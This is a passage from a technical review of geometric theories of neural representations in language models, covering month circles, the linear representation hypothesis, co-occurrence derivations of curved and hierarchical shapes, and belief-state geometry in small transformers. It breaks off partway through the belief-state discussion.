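# Geometric theories of neural representations: what they would have to explain, and whether interpretability can be built on them

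## What a geometric theory of neural representations would be

A geometric theory of neural representations would be a set of general laws about the shapes that a neural network's internal numbers form when it processes related inputs. The months of the year are the usual example. In several language models (networks that learn to predict the next word of a text), the internal numbers for the twelve month names lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. The models learned this arrangement without anyone programming it. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, have found similar arrangements for weekdays, historical years, numbers and colours. Some of them think these arrangements follow laws general enough to explain how models reach their outputs, and that engineers could use the laws to control models better. No such theory exists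 yet, but there are many findings, mathematical derivations for a few of them, and a research programme that the company Goodfire set out most fully in May 2026.

### From a word to a point

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation, and the next layer computes new activations from these. The list has several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, an activation fixes a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that inputs that produce similar activations are close together in this space. A direction is a straight line through the space. Researchers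 often take a direction to represent one concept and the position along it to represent the concept's strength.

To see how a model represents the months, a researcher can run it on sentences that differ only in the month, record the activation at the month's token in one layer, and average over the sentences for each month. This gives twelve points in a space with too many dimensions to draw. The researcher can plot them using their first two or three principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circles of months and weekdays in such plots for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circular arrangement of the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The distances, angles and shapes in such a set of points make up its representation geometry.

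Plots of this kind can mislead. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, point out that principal components find the flat region that contains a curved surface, but that other methods are needed to find the surface itself. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), suspects that what looks like noise beyond the first few components, which these plots leave out, may be essential to the geometry because it could help the model tell neighbouring values apart.

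A representation manifold is a smooth curve or surface in activation space on which the values of one concept lie. For the months, the data are twelve points and the researcher supplies the curve between them, so whether the parts of the curve between the points correspond to anything needs a separate test. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this for the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. If the weekday circle were a continuous scale of time, an activation for late Monday should lie well on the way to Tuesday. Clock times did shift the activations in the right order, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them about as much. The days behaved like seven separate states arranged in a circle. The months would need their own test, but this result is a reason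 to be careful with the word "manifold" when the curve or surface has been fitted to only a few points.

A shape in a plot is also no evidence that the model uses it. Researchers test this with interventions, which are experiments that replace or change an activation during a run and measure the effect on the output. Steering is an intervention meant to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. Linear steering moves an activation along a straight line, for instance by adding the average difference between activations for true and for false statements. Manifold steering moves it along a fitted representation manifold. On the month circle, the straight line from January to July passes through the middle, where no month lies, while manifold steering follows the curve through the spring months.

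### What "linear" means

Most recent interpretability work has rested on a simpler picture than circles and curves. The linear representation hypothesis claims that models encode concepts as single directions that add together. If W₁ is the direction for one concept and x₁ is its strength on a given input, then

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The intuition comes from older work on word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Anthropic researchers gave the hypothesis its current form in 2022. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 16 papers that used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025.

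The evidence for linearity is considerable. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, refusal, and the latitude and longitude of places. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model wrote more about the bridge. An apparent failure of linearity can mean that the researcher looked for the wrong concept. In one case, researchers tried to read the board from the activations of a small model trained on records of Othello games. They used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The probe was right only 62 to 75% of the time when distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% of the time when distinguishing "my" stones from "your" stones.

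The circles are harder to explain away. Engels and colleagues gave a criterion for when a concept needs more than one dimension. A feature (their word for a concept as the model encodes it) is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that are never active together. An ideal circle does not split into independent parts. Its coordinates satisfy a² + b² = r², where r is the radius, so knowing a leaves at most two possible values for b, however the axes are rotated. Real activations are messier, so the team measured degrees of reducibility. By these measures, weekdays in GPT-2 were more likely to be irreducible than typical clusters.

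It would be natural to conclude that the months refute the hypothesis. That depends on which hypothesis. In the 2024 note, Olah conceded that Anthropic's earlier wording had run two claims together: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The mathematical sense has two requirements. Features must combine by addition, and a feature's intensity must correspond to scaling. A circle can meet both. Let U and V be two perpendicular directions, and let a month at angle θ contribute

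r cos θ · U + r sin θ · V

to the activation. The angle gives the month, the radius r gives its intensity, and the whole expression adds to whatever else the activation carries. Every single month then has its own ray out from the centre, and a linear probe can look for it along that ray. Olah thought this second sense much the deeper one. If some features turn out to have several dimensions, he wrote, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, whereas a failure of mathematical linearity would send researchers "back to the drawing board". Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat region of few dimensions, and non-linear only in that the region has more than one.

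Other senses are also in use. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which the activation is a sum of directions, from linear accessibility, in which the next layer can recover each feature's strength linearly. Lee and colleagues argue that the usual claim is too loose to test. The strong version says that models represent all features as directions. It is testable, and the circles count against it. The weak version says that models represent some features this way. No counterexample can refute it, because the feature in question may be one of the others. Lee and colleagues propose stating each claim for one model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and specifying whether it means that the feature can be read from the activation or that the model uses it.

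Geometric claims need to be tested as strictly as linear ones. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so it is at least as easy to claim without testing that a concept lies on a manifold as it is to claim that the concept is a direction.

### Goodfire's programme

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues published on 7 May 2026, is the fullest statement of what a geometric theory is supposed to deliver. It is the first post in Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026). Later posts cover steering, an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, and whether sparse autoencoders (small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large list) can capture curved shapes.

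Geiger and colleagues compare neural networks to ordinary software. A program keeps information in data structures, such as lists and lookup tables, and its operations turn old structures into new ones. They hold that geometric shapes are the data structures of neural networks. They conclude that nobody can fully understand a network's computation without understanding its shapes, just as nobody could fully explain how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are. This leads to three levels of analysis, in the tradition of the neuroscientist David Marr: representation, computation and behaviour. When a model is asked which month comes six months after August, the representation is some arrangement of the months and numbers in activation space, the computation is some procedure that gets from August to February, and the behaviour is a set of probabilities over possible answers. Geiger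 and colleagues hope that an account covering all three levels would let engineers know when a model will fail, debug it, and audit it with confidence.

Its much smaller worked example is a network that Goodfire trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls about in a valley. The activations for different car positions formed a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly over the terrain in the predicted frame, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the picture or made the car jump.

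The post closes with Charles Darwin's description of his mind as a machine for "grinding general laws out of large collections of facts". Geiger and colleagues expect AI research agents to collect the facts soon, and people to derive the laws. This is a hope about method, and they don't propose a law themselves. There is good evidence that curved arrangements exist, and the post cites dozens of papers for it. The stronger claim, that understanding requires studying them, rests mostly on the comparison with software. That comparison is incomplete, because a person who knows how a laptop stores numbers still has to find out which of them a given program reads. The objection to linear methods covers only the view that a concept is a direction and its intensity a magnitude. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "linear" has several principled definitions, some of which allow curved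 geometry.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a claim that geometry unlocks control is also a claim about what the company may be able to sell. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a platform for understanding and debugging a customer's models. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. This commercial interest is a reason to prefer the measurements to the framing, but not to discard the findings, since outsiders can check them and have checked the weekday findings. Other groups, such as Simplex and the Insight + Interaction Lab, also work in the area, which Shallow Review's *Representation structure and geometry* estimates has the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers. Opinion also varies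 within Goodfire. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata argued in October 2026 that most neurons in an older model have one main meaning each, which would make single neurons a more natural place to look than shapes.

### The ancestor in neuroscience

Neuroscientists turned to geometry earlier, because describing each neuron on its own explained little. Once they could record many neurons at a time, they found that single neurons often respond to a mixture of variables. Chung and Abbott review the alternative, neural population geometry, which treats each neuron's activity as one coordinate of a "neural state space" and studies the shape that the whole population's activity traces there. In mammals, for example, the activity of the system that tracks head direction forms a ring.

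This literature also contains a result close to a law. All the responses to pictures of dogs, from every angle and at every size, form one cloud or surface in state space, and the responses to cats form another. Theorists derived how many such categories a population of a given size can hold while a flat boundary can still separate them. This number, the manifold capacity, depends on the dimension, radius and correlations of the surfaces. Small, low-dimensional surfaces give a high capacity, and a lower dimension can offset a larger radius, or the reverse. Researchers have since used the theory to track how categories emerge from layer to layer in artificial networks for vision, speech and language. The theory describes how well a network keeps categories apart, but it does not explain why the months should be arranged in calendar order.

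### What such a theory would have to answer

The months bring out five questions, and an answer to one of them settles little about the rest.

1. Why does a concept have the shape it has? The months could have formed a line from January to December, or twelve unrelated points. A theory should say in advance which concepts will give circles and which will give lines.
2. How do many shapes share one space? Models appear to store more concepts than a layer has dimensions, at the cost of interference between them, a condition called superposition. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of many small flat regions, nearly perpendicular to one another, with the month circle in one of them. Crowding might also produce shapes: *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that month circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that were one-dimensional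 to begin with.
3. Does computation use the shapes? Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models calculate with them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August with the same base-10 addition that it uses for plain numbers, although its months do form a circle at the input.
4. Do the shapes predict behaviour? If an activation moves one twelfth of the way round, the model's answer should change by about a month, and somebody should be able to say so before running the experiment.
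5. Do the shapes recur across models? Lee and colleagues warn that a finding in one model guarantees nothing about another with different data or a different architecture. If every new model needed its own atlas, there would be little for general laws to be about.

The word "law" covers claims of very different strength. The weakest only describe an observed regularity, such as the sphere-like arrangement of night-sky objects that *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports in Mistral Large 2. Stronger claims derive a shape from stated assumptions. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the month circle from the premise that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. A third kind of claim predicts what an intervention will do. *Manifold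 Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that distances along the month curve in Llama 3.1 8B roughly match distances between the model's output probabilities, which suggests that equal steps along the curve should change the output by equal amounts.

Engineers who want to control a model need predictions of that last kind, which are also the easiest to refute. Gupta and colleagues moved activations round the weekday circle in equal steps. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, close to the output, behaviour changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2, it barely changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. The same circle in the same model supports the prediction at one layer and contradicts it at another, so a law about equal steps would have to include the layer as a variable.

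## How the statistics of text give a concept its shape

The circle of months is one of the few shapes in a language model that has a mathematical derivation. Karkada and colleagues derive it from co-occurrence statistics, which record how often pairs of words appear near each other in text, compared with chance. Researchers can collect these statistics before training any network and use the derivation to predict which concepts will form circles and which will form open curves. The proof covers only word embeddings, which are older and simpler than language models. Whether the same cause produces the circles inside large language models is an empirical question, and the evidence is less complete.

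### From word counts to coordinates

Let P(i, j) be the probability of finding words i and j within a few words of each other. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, this would equal P(i)P(j), the product of their separate frequencies. Karkada and colleagues compare the two quantities with

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

This value is 0 for a pair of words that co-occurs as often as expected by chance, 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs. For pairs close to chance, it almost equals the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)), a standard measure of association. The values for all pairs form a matrix, a table with one row and one column per word.

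Word2vec, the best-known embedding method, doesn't build this matrix. It goes through a text and repeatedly adjusts each word's list of numbers (its vector), moving the vectors of words that appear together closer and those of unrelated words apart. In earlier work, Dhruva Karkada and others showed that the result is approximately the same as fitting the matrix directly, which means choosing vectors so that each pair's inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is as close as possible to the pair's entry in M.

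The best fit uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word and a special property. Replace each word's number with a weighted sum of all the words' numbers, taking the weights from that word's row of M, and the same list comes back multiplied by a constant. The constant is the eigenvalue, and a large one means that the pattern accounts for much of the matrix. An embedding with d coordinates keeps the d strongest patterns. On an eigenvector φ with eigenvalue λ, word i has the coordinate

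w(i) = φ(i) √|λ|

The principal components of the embeddings are therefore the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence matrix M. If the embedding has enough coordinates to reproduce the whole matrix, the same rule applies to any small group of words, so the shape formed by the months depends only on the twelve-by-twelve block of M that pairs months with months.

### Why the patterns are waves

Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Put each month at an angle θ on a circle and give it the number cos θ. For any month, the two months that lie an angle φ before it and after it have equal weights, and their numbers add up to

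cos(θ − φ) + cos(θ + φ) = 2 cos φ · cos θ

Each such pair contributes a multiple of cos θ, and the multiple is the same for every month, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector whatever the weights are. The sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue, and together the two trace a circle. Waves that complete two, three or more cycles in the year are eigenvectors too.

The symmetry alone produces the waves. The rate at which association falls with the interval only determines their sizes. In Wikipedia, the fall is roughly exponential. Let x be a month's position on a scale from −1 to 1, so that the year has length 2, and let σ be the distance over which association falls by a factor of about 2.7. A month's embedding is then

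w(x) = √(2/12) · [a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, a₃ cos 3πx, …]

with amplitudes

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

The table uses σ = 0.5, which means association falls by that factor every three months. A mode is a cosine and sine pair with the same number of cycles. For each of the first three modes, the table gives the amplitude and the distance the mode puts between the two months in each of two pairs. The distances leave out the common factor √(2/12).

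| Mode | Cycles per year | Amplitude | January to February | January to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The formula for aₙ is exact only for a very large number of words. The version for exactly twelve gives 0.55, 0.32 and 0.23.

Mode 1 is the familiar circle. Mode 2 completes two cycles a year, so it puts January and July in the same place. When mode 2 is plotted as height above the circle, two opposite parts of the year are raised and the parts between them are lowered, which gives the saddle shape seen in three-dimensional plots of the months. Mode 3 adds a finer ripple. Mode 1 accounts for most of the separation between January and July, but all three modes contribute about equally to separating January from February, because faster waves change more from one month to the next. With twelve months and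 this σ, the flat circle accounts for about 56% of the variance but only about 14% of the squared distance between neighbouring months. This supports Chris Olah's suspicion that the components beyond the first few help a model tell neighbouring values apart.

Historical years do not wrap around, so the cosine argument fails near the ends of the sequence, where a year has close neighbours on only one side. Karkada and colleagues solve this case separately for exponential decay. The patterns are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles over the range. The result is a rippled, open curve, something like a horseshoe.

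The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date or a location from a curved arrangement. A weighted sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, and adding faster waves improves the approximation. On a cyclic scale, the slowest sine accounts for 61% of the variance in position and the first five together for 89%. With r principal components, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for a one-dimensional concept and as 1/√r for a map. This weakens one common argument for the linear representation hypothesis, because a linear probe can read the year along a direction even if the years lie on a curve.

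### Tests on Wikipedia and on language models

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text. They first confirmed the assumption that association between months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. The exception is where the matrix pairs a month with itself, which shifts all the eigenvalues by the same amount and so leaves their order unchanged. The months formed the predicted circle, except for "May", which is out of place because it is also a common verb. The researchers therefore left it out when computing the principal components. When they treated each of the 365 dates as a single word, plots of one component against another also followed the predicted curves.

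The years from 1700 to 2020 did the same, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that the association between them no longer depends on the interval alone. Because the kinks appear where the text breaks the symmetry, they are better evidence for the proposed cause than another smooth curve would be.

For the decoding result, they repeatedly trained linear probes on 60 of the years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on another 60. The training error fell at the predicted rate as the probe used more components. The error on the held-out years peaked when the number of components reached the number of training years, a standard sign of overfitting.

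The theory also matched activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, in which months formed a circle and years a rippled curve. Some departures from the theory arose because the model splits numbers into single digits, which gives 1735 and 1835 similar activations. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues predicted patterns from the distances between the states' centres, and found similar slow variation across the map in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B. This agreement is looser, because they chose the rate of decay with distance by eye and set aside Gemma's strongest pattern on the grounds that it picked out states whose names have two tokens.

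The predicted absolute size of the waves is generally wrong, but their relative sizes and frequencies appear correct. The simplest version of the proof assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while about half of the Wikipedia matrix's eigenvalues are negative.

### Why the loop survives without the month counts

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on the month-by-month block of the matrix by erasing that block, and the months still formed a circle in calendar order. Their abstract describes the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but according to their appendix they changed the matrix and left the text alone. They set every entry that pairs two months to zero, as if months co-occurred exactly as often as chance predicts, and then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than the 25,000 words. The inner products of the month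 embeddings came close to the erased values.

The explanation is that many other words have a season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that each word i has a seasonal centre tᵢ, and that its probability at time of year t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is a symmetric bump that averages to zero over the year. Averaging over all seasons gives

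P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the interval between the two centres. The time of year is a latent variable here, meaning that it never appears in the counts but affects all of them. Translation symmetry now follows from the model and no longer has to be a separate assumption. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the erased block has 144 entries however large the vocabulary is. An embedding with limited dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns, and erasing so few entries barely changes them. The months then take their places from the company they keep with words such as "ski".

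Karkada and colleagues tested this with much smaller matrices, again with the entries for pairs of months set to zero. They could recover the calendar order from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, but not from the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen". Adding more helper words improved the reconstruction, and it improved faster with seasonal words than with random ones. They identified seasonal words by how closely their embeddings aligned with those of the months, so the choice of helpers already used information about the calendar. Still, the failure of the number words shows that the choice of vocabulary matters.

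Filtering out the sentences that mention the concept directly would therefore do little to remove such a shape from a word embedding.

### Whether distance along the curve means anything

Calendar order is a fairly weak thing to get right. A stronger claim is that distances along the curve match distances in the concept, so that January to March is twice as far as January to February. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, state conditions under which this holds. They do not start from text statistics. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the days of the year with the shorter way round the calendar, and make two assumptions. The first is that values and representations match one to one and continuously, which gives the representation manifold the same connectedness as the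 concept: a cycle gives a loop and a timeline gives an open curve. The second is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one) is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance between the values. It then follows that

length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

The constant only sets the unit of measurement, so we can recover distances in the concept by measuring along the curve, but not by measuring in a straight line through activation space.

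Modell and colleagues checked this on three concepts. For calendar dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, the two kinds of distance had a correlation of 0.97. For colour names in the same model, they judged the match only weakly plausible. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 lay in almost perfect order, but the distances did not fit because recent years were too far apart. They then tried a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation rose to 0.99. Since they chose this scale after the plain one had failed, it needs a test on another model before it counts as a confirmed prediction.

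The result for years fits poorly with translation symmetry, under which 1910 and 1920 should be as far apart as 1980 and 1990. People may write about recent years in finer detail, in which case the symmetry would hold better in some collections of text than in others. The two studies are also hard to compare directly because they used different models and different ways of extracting the years.

Exponential decay also conflicts mathematically with the length formula, because it makes the squared distance between two close neighbours proportional to their separation, not to its square. Adding ever more words between January and February would lengthen the path through them without limit, so the formula cannot hold for the full curve, though it can hold for a projection onto the first few principal components, where only the slow waves remain and the curve is smooth. Modell and colleagues found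 that distances in the text embeddings matched only after such a projection, but they attribute this to meaning being richer than a simple scale of dates or hues.

They also suggest why the curves bend into extra dimensions. A layer can easily compute weighted sums of an activation's numbers. If a value z lies along a straight line, a weighted sum can return z but not z² or z³. If the curve bends through more dimensions, weighted sums can return those too, which makes it more useful to the next layer. The co-occurrence account explains the same ripples without appealing to usefulness. Both could be true of a deep model, with text statistics creating the bends and training preserving them because they help.

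### Hierarchies

Birds and fish are branches of a tree rather than positions on a scale. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the argument to this case. Nava and Wyart also worked on the derivation for the months of the year, so their paper broadens that theory but does not independently support it.

They take their trees from WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, so "owl" leads to "bird", then "animal", then "organism". They measure the distance between two words by counting the links between them, and find that average association falls roughly exponentially with distance. Individual pairs vary around the average, but they ignore this variation in the proof.

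In a perfectly regular tree, swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances unchanged. This symmetry plays the same role as shifting the calendar did for the months, and it leads to two kinds of eigenvector. Some depend only on a word's level in the tree. The others contrast the two sides of a single branching point, with positive numbers on one side, negative numbers on the other and zero everywhere else. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading contrast at a higher branching point has an eigenvalue at least as large as that at a lower one, so the principal components separate broad categories before finer ones.

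Their example has seven words: organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish. The first component has the same sign for all seven, and the second separates plants from animals. The next two separate bird from fish and flower from tree. These two have equal variance, so a plot may show any mixture of them. With the decay rate the researchers fitted, the split between plants and animals has about 1.5 times the variance of each finer split.

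A broader test used trees of 15 words sampled from many parts of WordNet and compared the leading components with the predicted ones. Word embeddings matched the predictions much better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. So did the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score each possible next token.

Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier proposed an explanation based on usefulness. Steering a model from "bird" to "fish" should not change the probability that it is talking about an animal, so the vector for "bird" should be the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular component. Gemma's vectors come close to this arrangement. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same arrangement in vectors that they built from the fitted decay curve alone. They conclude that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The first claim seems right, but the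 second goes beyond their evidence, which shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern but not whether usefulness also played a part in Gemma's training. The sample also excludes ambiguous words.

Parts of both theories go back to *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, which Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published in 2019. According to Karkada and colleagues, the paper shows that a linear network trained on artificial data about positions on a ring forms a circular internal representation. Nava and Wyart credit it with a theory of hierarchies for networks trained on labelled examples. The newer papers connect these ideas to ordinary text, which has no labels.

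### How far the account reaches into deep models

At each layer of a language model, attention (the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into a token's activation) changes a word's vector according to the surrounding text. For example, the word "May" on its own stays off the month circle in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but after the words "The month of the year is", it moves towards its place on the circle as it passes through the layers. A fixed table of word pairs cannot explain that movement, or the shapes that a model forms from the prompt alone.

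Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, make this into a general objection. Each layer reshapes the geometry, they argue, so statistics that ignore the model cannot fully explain it. They propose to use the model's own average attention. For each attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer), they measure P(s, t), the average attention from token s to token t over a large sample of text. The head's average contribution to token s is then approximately

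Σₜ P(s, t) · v(cₜ)

where cₜ is the average activation of token t and v is the head's fixed transformation of it. They start from the model's input embeddings, add these contributions, apply the rest of the layer's computation once to each average, and repeat for the next layer. This predicts the average activation of each token at every layer.

Adler and colleagues' predictions were good. Their mean cosine similarity with the true averages, taken over layers, was 0.91 for GPT-2 and 0.83 for Gemma 2, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores fell to 0.83 and 0.72 when co-occurrence counts replaced average attention, and to 0.80 and 0.69 when each token was run through the model with no context. Adler and colleagues stress that co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of attention, but the no-context scores suggest a more modest reading. Co-occurrence improves on no context by only 0.03 in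 each model, while average attention improves on it by 0.11 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Gemma 2.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to co-occurrence, because each head has its own attention table while the co-occurrence version uses the same table throughout. In the third model, Qwen-3-14B, the co-occurrence version became numerically unstable, and in two Llama models the method needs a correction to be accurate. The scores cover only the 1,000 most frequent tokens and do not test whether any concept forms a circle. Every version also starts from the model's input embeddings, which may already contain the geometry that co-occurrence predicts. The objection therefore holds for the later layers, but it does not count against co-occurrence as the source of the initial arrangement.

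Evidence from early training is more favourable to the co-occurrence account. Adler and colleagues took saved copies of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, from many points in training. They replaced the attention output for frequent tokens with a prediction from average attention that ignores word order. For roughly the first 100 training steps, this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted text, even though they were improving quickly. What they had learned by then depended on which words were present, not on their order. After about step 128, the replacement made the predictions worse. This fits the idea that models first learn an arrangement from simple statistics and that later training builds on it. Adler and colleagues did not check when the months form a circle, so it is still a conjecture that the shapes themselves develop this way.

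### Waves appear in any smoothly ordered data

The derivation does not depend on the data being words. Any measurements whose similarity depends only on the distance between them have waves as principal components. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes this for signals whose statistics are the same at every position, and traces the observation to a 1973 paper. The relation is exact only in a limit, but the principal components of small patches from a photograph look like wave patterns.

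This has made neuroscientists wary. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) describes a case where all neurons follow one bell-shaped signal, so their activity is one-dimensional. If the recordings come from different sessions and start at slightly different times, the analysis returns extra components that resemble the signal's rate of change. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks that learn nuclear physics, uses the term "phantom oscillations" for waves that principal component analysis finds in data that contain none. They typically appear at several frequencies, one per component, and the slower ones explain more of the variance. Karkada and colleagues predict a very similar series of waves for the months.

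The month circle is still a property of the model, not an artefact. Principal component analysis only chooses the axes of the plot, and the distances between the months are the same whatever the axes. December is close to January in these embeddings, and smoothness alone would not produce this, because a smooth sequence with two ends gives an open curve.

This generality limits what the shape can show about its cause. Any process that makes the similarity between months fall evenly with their distance around the year would give the same waves. A network that learned the calendar from sentences such as "February follows January" could have the same circle as one that learned how the use of thousands of words varies with the season. The match between the theory and Gemma 2 2B is therefore weaker evidence for the theory's explanation than it looks. A more decisive test would change the statistics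 of the training text, train a language model on it, and check whether the shape changes as predicted. The experiment with the erased month counts comes closest, but it covers only word embeddings.

The Wikipedia embeddings also show why a circle alone is not evidence that a model uses it. They contain the month circle and its ripples, but there are no later layers to compute with it.

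## How prediction and context shape what a model represents

Co-occurrence statistics usually ignore word order, but a model has to use it to predict the next token. A second account of where shapes come from starts with this prediction task. Researchers work out what an ideal predictor would need to keep track of, derive the exact geometry of that information, and look for the same geometry in a trained model's activations. However, they can only derive it if they know the process that generated the data, and nobody knows that process for ordinary text.

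### Belief states

A hidden Markov process generates sequences from a set of hidden states. At each step, it emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, given the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is called the belief state. The term describes what an ideal observer should calculate and implies nothing about whether a model has convictions.

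Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each token has its own table of probabilities. The table for A gives the probability that the process emits A and makes each possible move:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
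| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

Call this table T(A), and write the belief state as a row of three numbers, η. After seeing A, the observer should update to

η′ = η T(A) / (sum of the entries of η T(A))

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. Multiplying by the table gives

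- state 1: ⅓ (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425) = 0.2833
- state 2: ⅓ (0.00375 + 0.0675 + 0.00375) = 0.025
- state 3: ⅓ (0.00375 + 0.00375 + 0.0675) = 0.025

These add up to 0.3333, the total probability of seeing A. Dividing each by this sum gives the new belief state, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only two dimensions, so every belief state is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for complete uncertainty. If the triangle has a height of 1, the point's distance from each side equals the probability of the state at the opposite corner. Seeing A therefore moves the point from the centre to a place near corner 1, 0.85 from the opposite side and 0.075 from each of the other two.

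The same rule gives the points for longer sequences:

| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, then A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, then B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, then A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens in a different order but give different points. Each token's update squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region inside it. In longer sequences this happens many times, and for Mess3 the reachable points form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

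### A shape predicted in advance

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on sequences from Mess3. It had four layers and 64 numbers in each activation, and it received only the tokens. They then fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations to the belief states that the theory assigns to the inputs. The activations formed the predicted fractal in a plane identified by the map. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it remained when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting method.

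This is an impressive match, but a model that represented only next-token probabilities would pass the same test. In Mess3, those probabilities are linearly equivalent to the belief states, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out.

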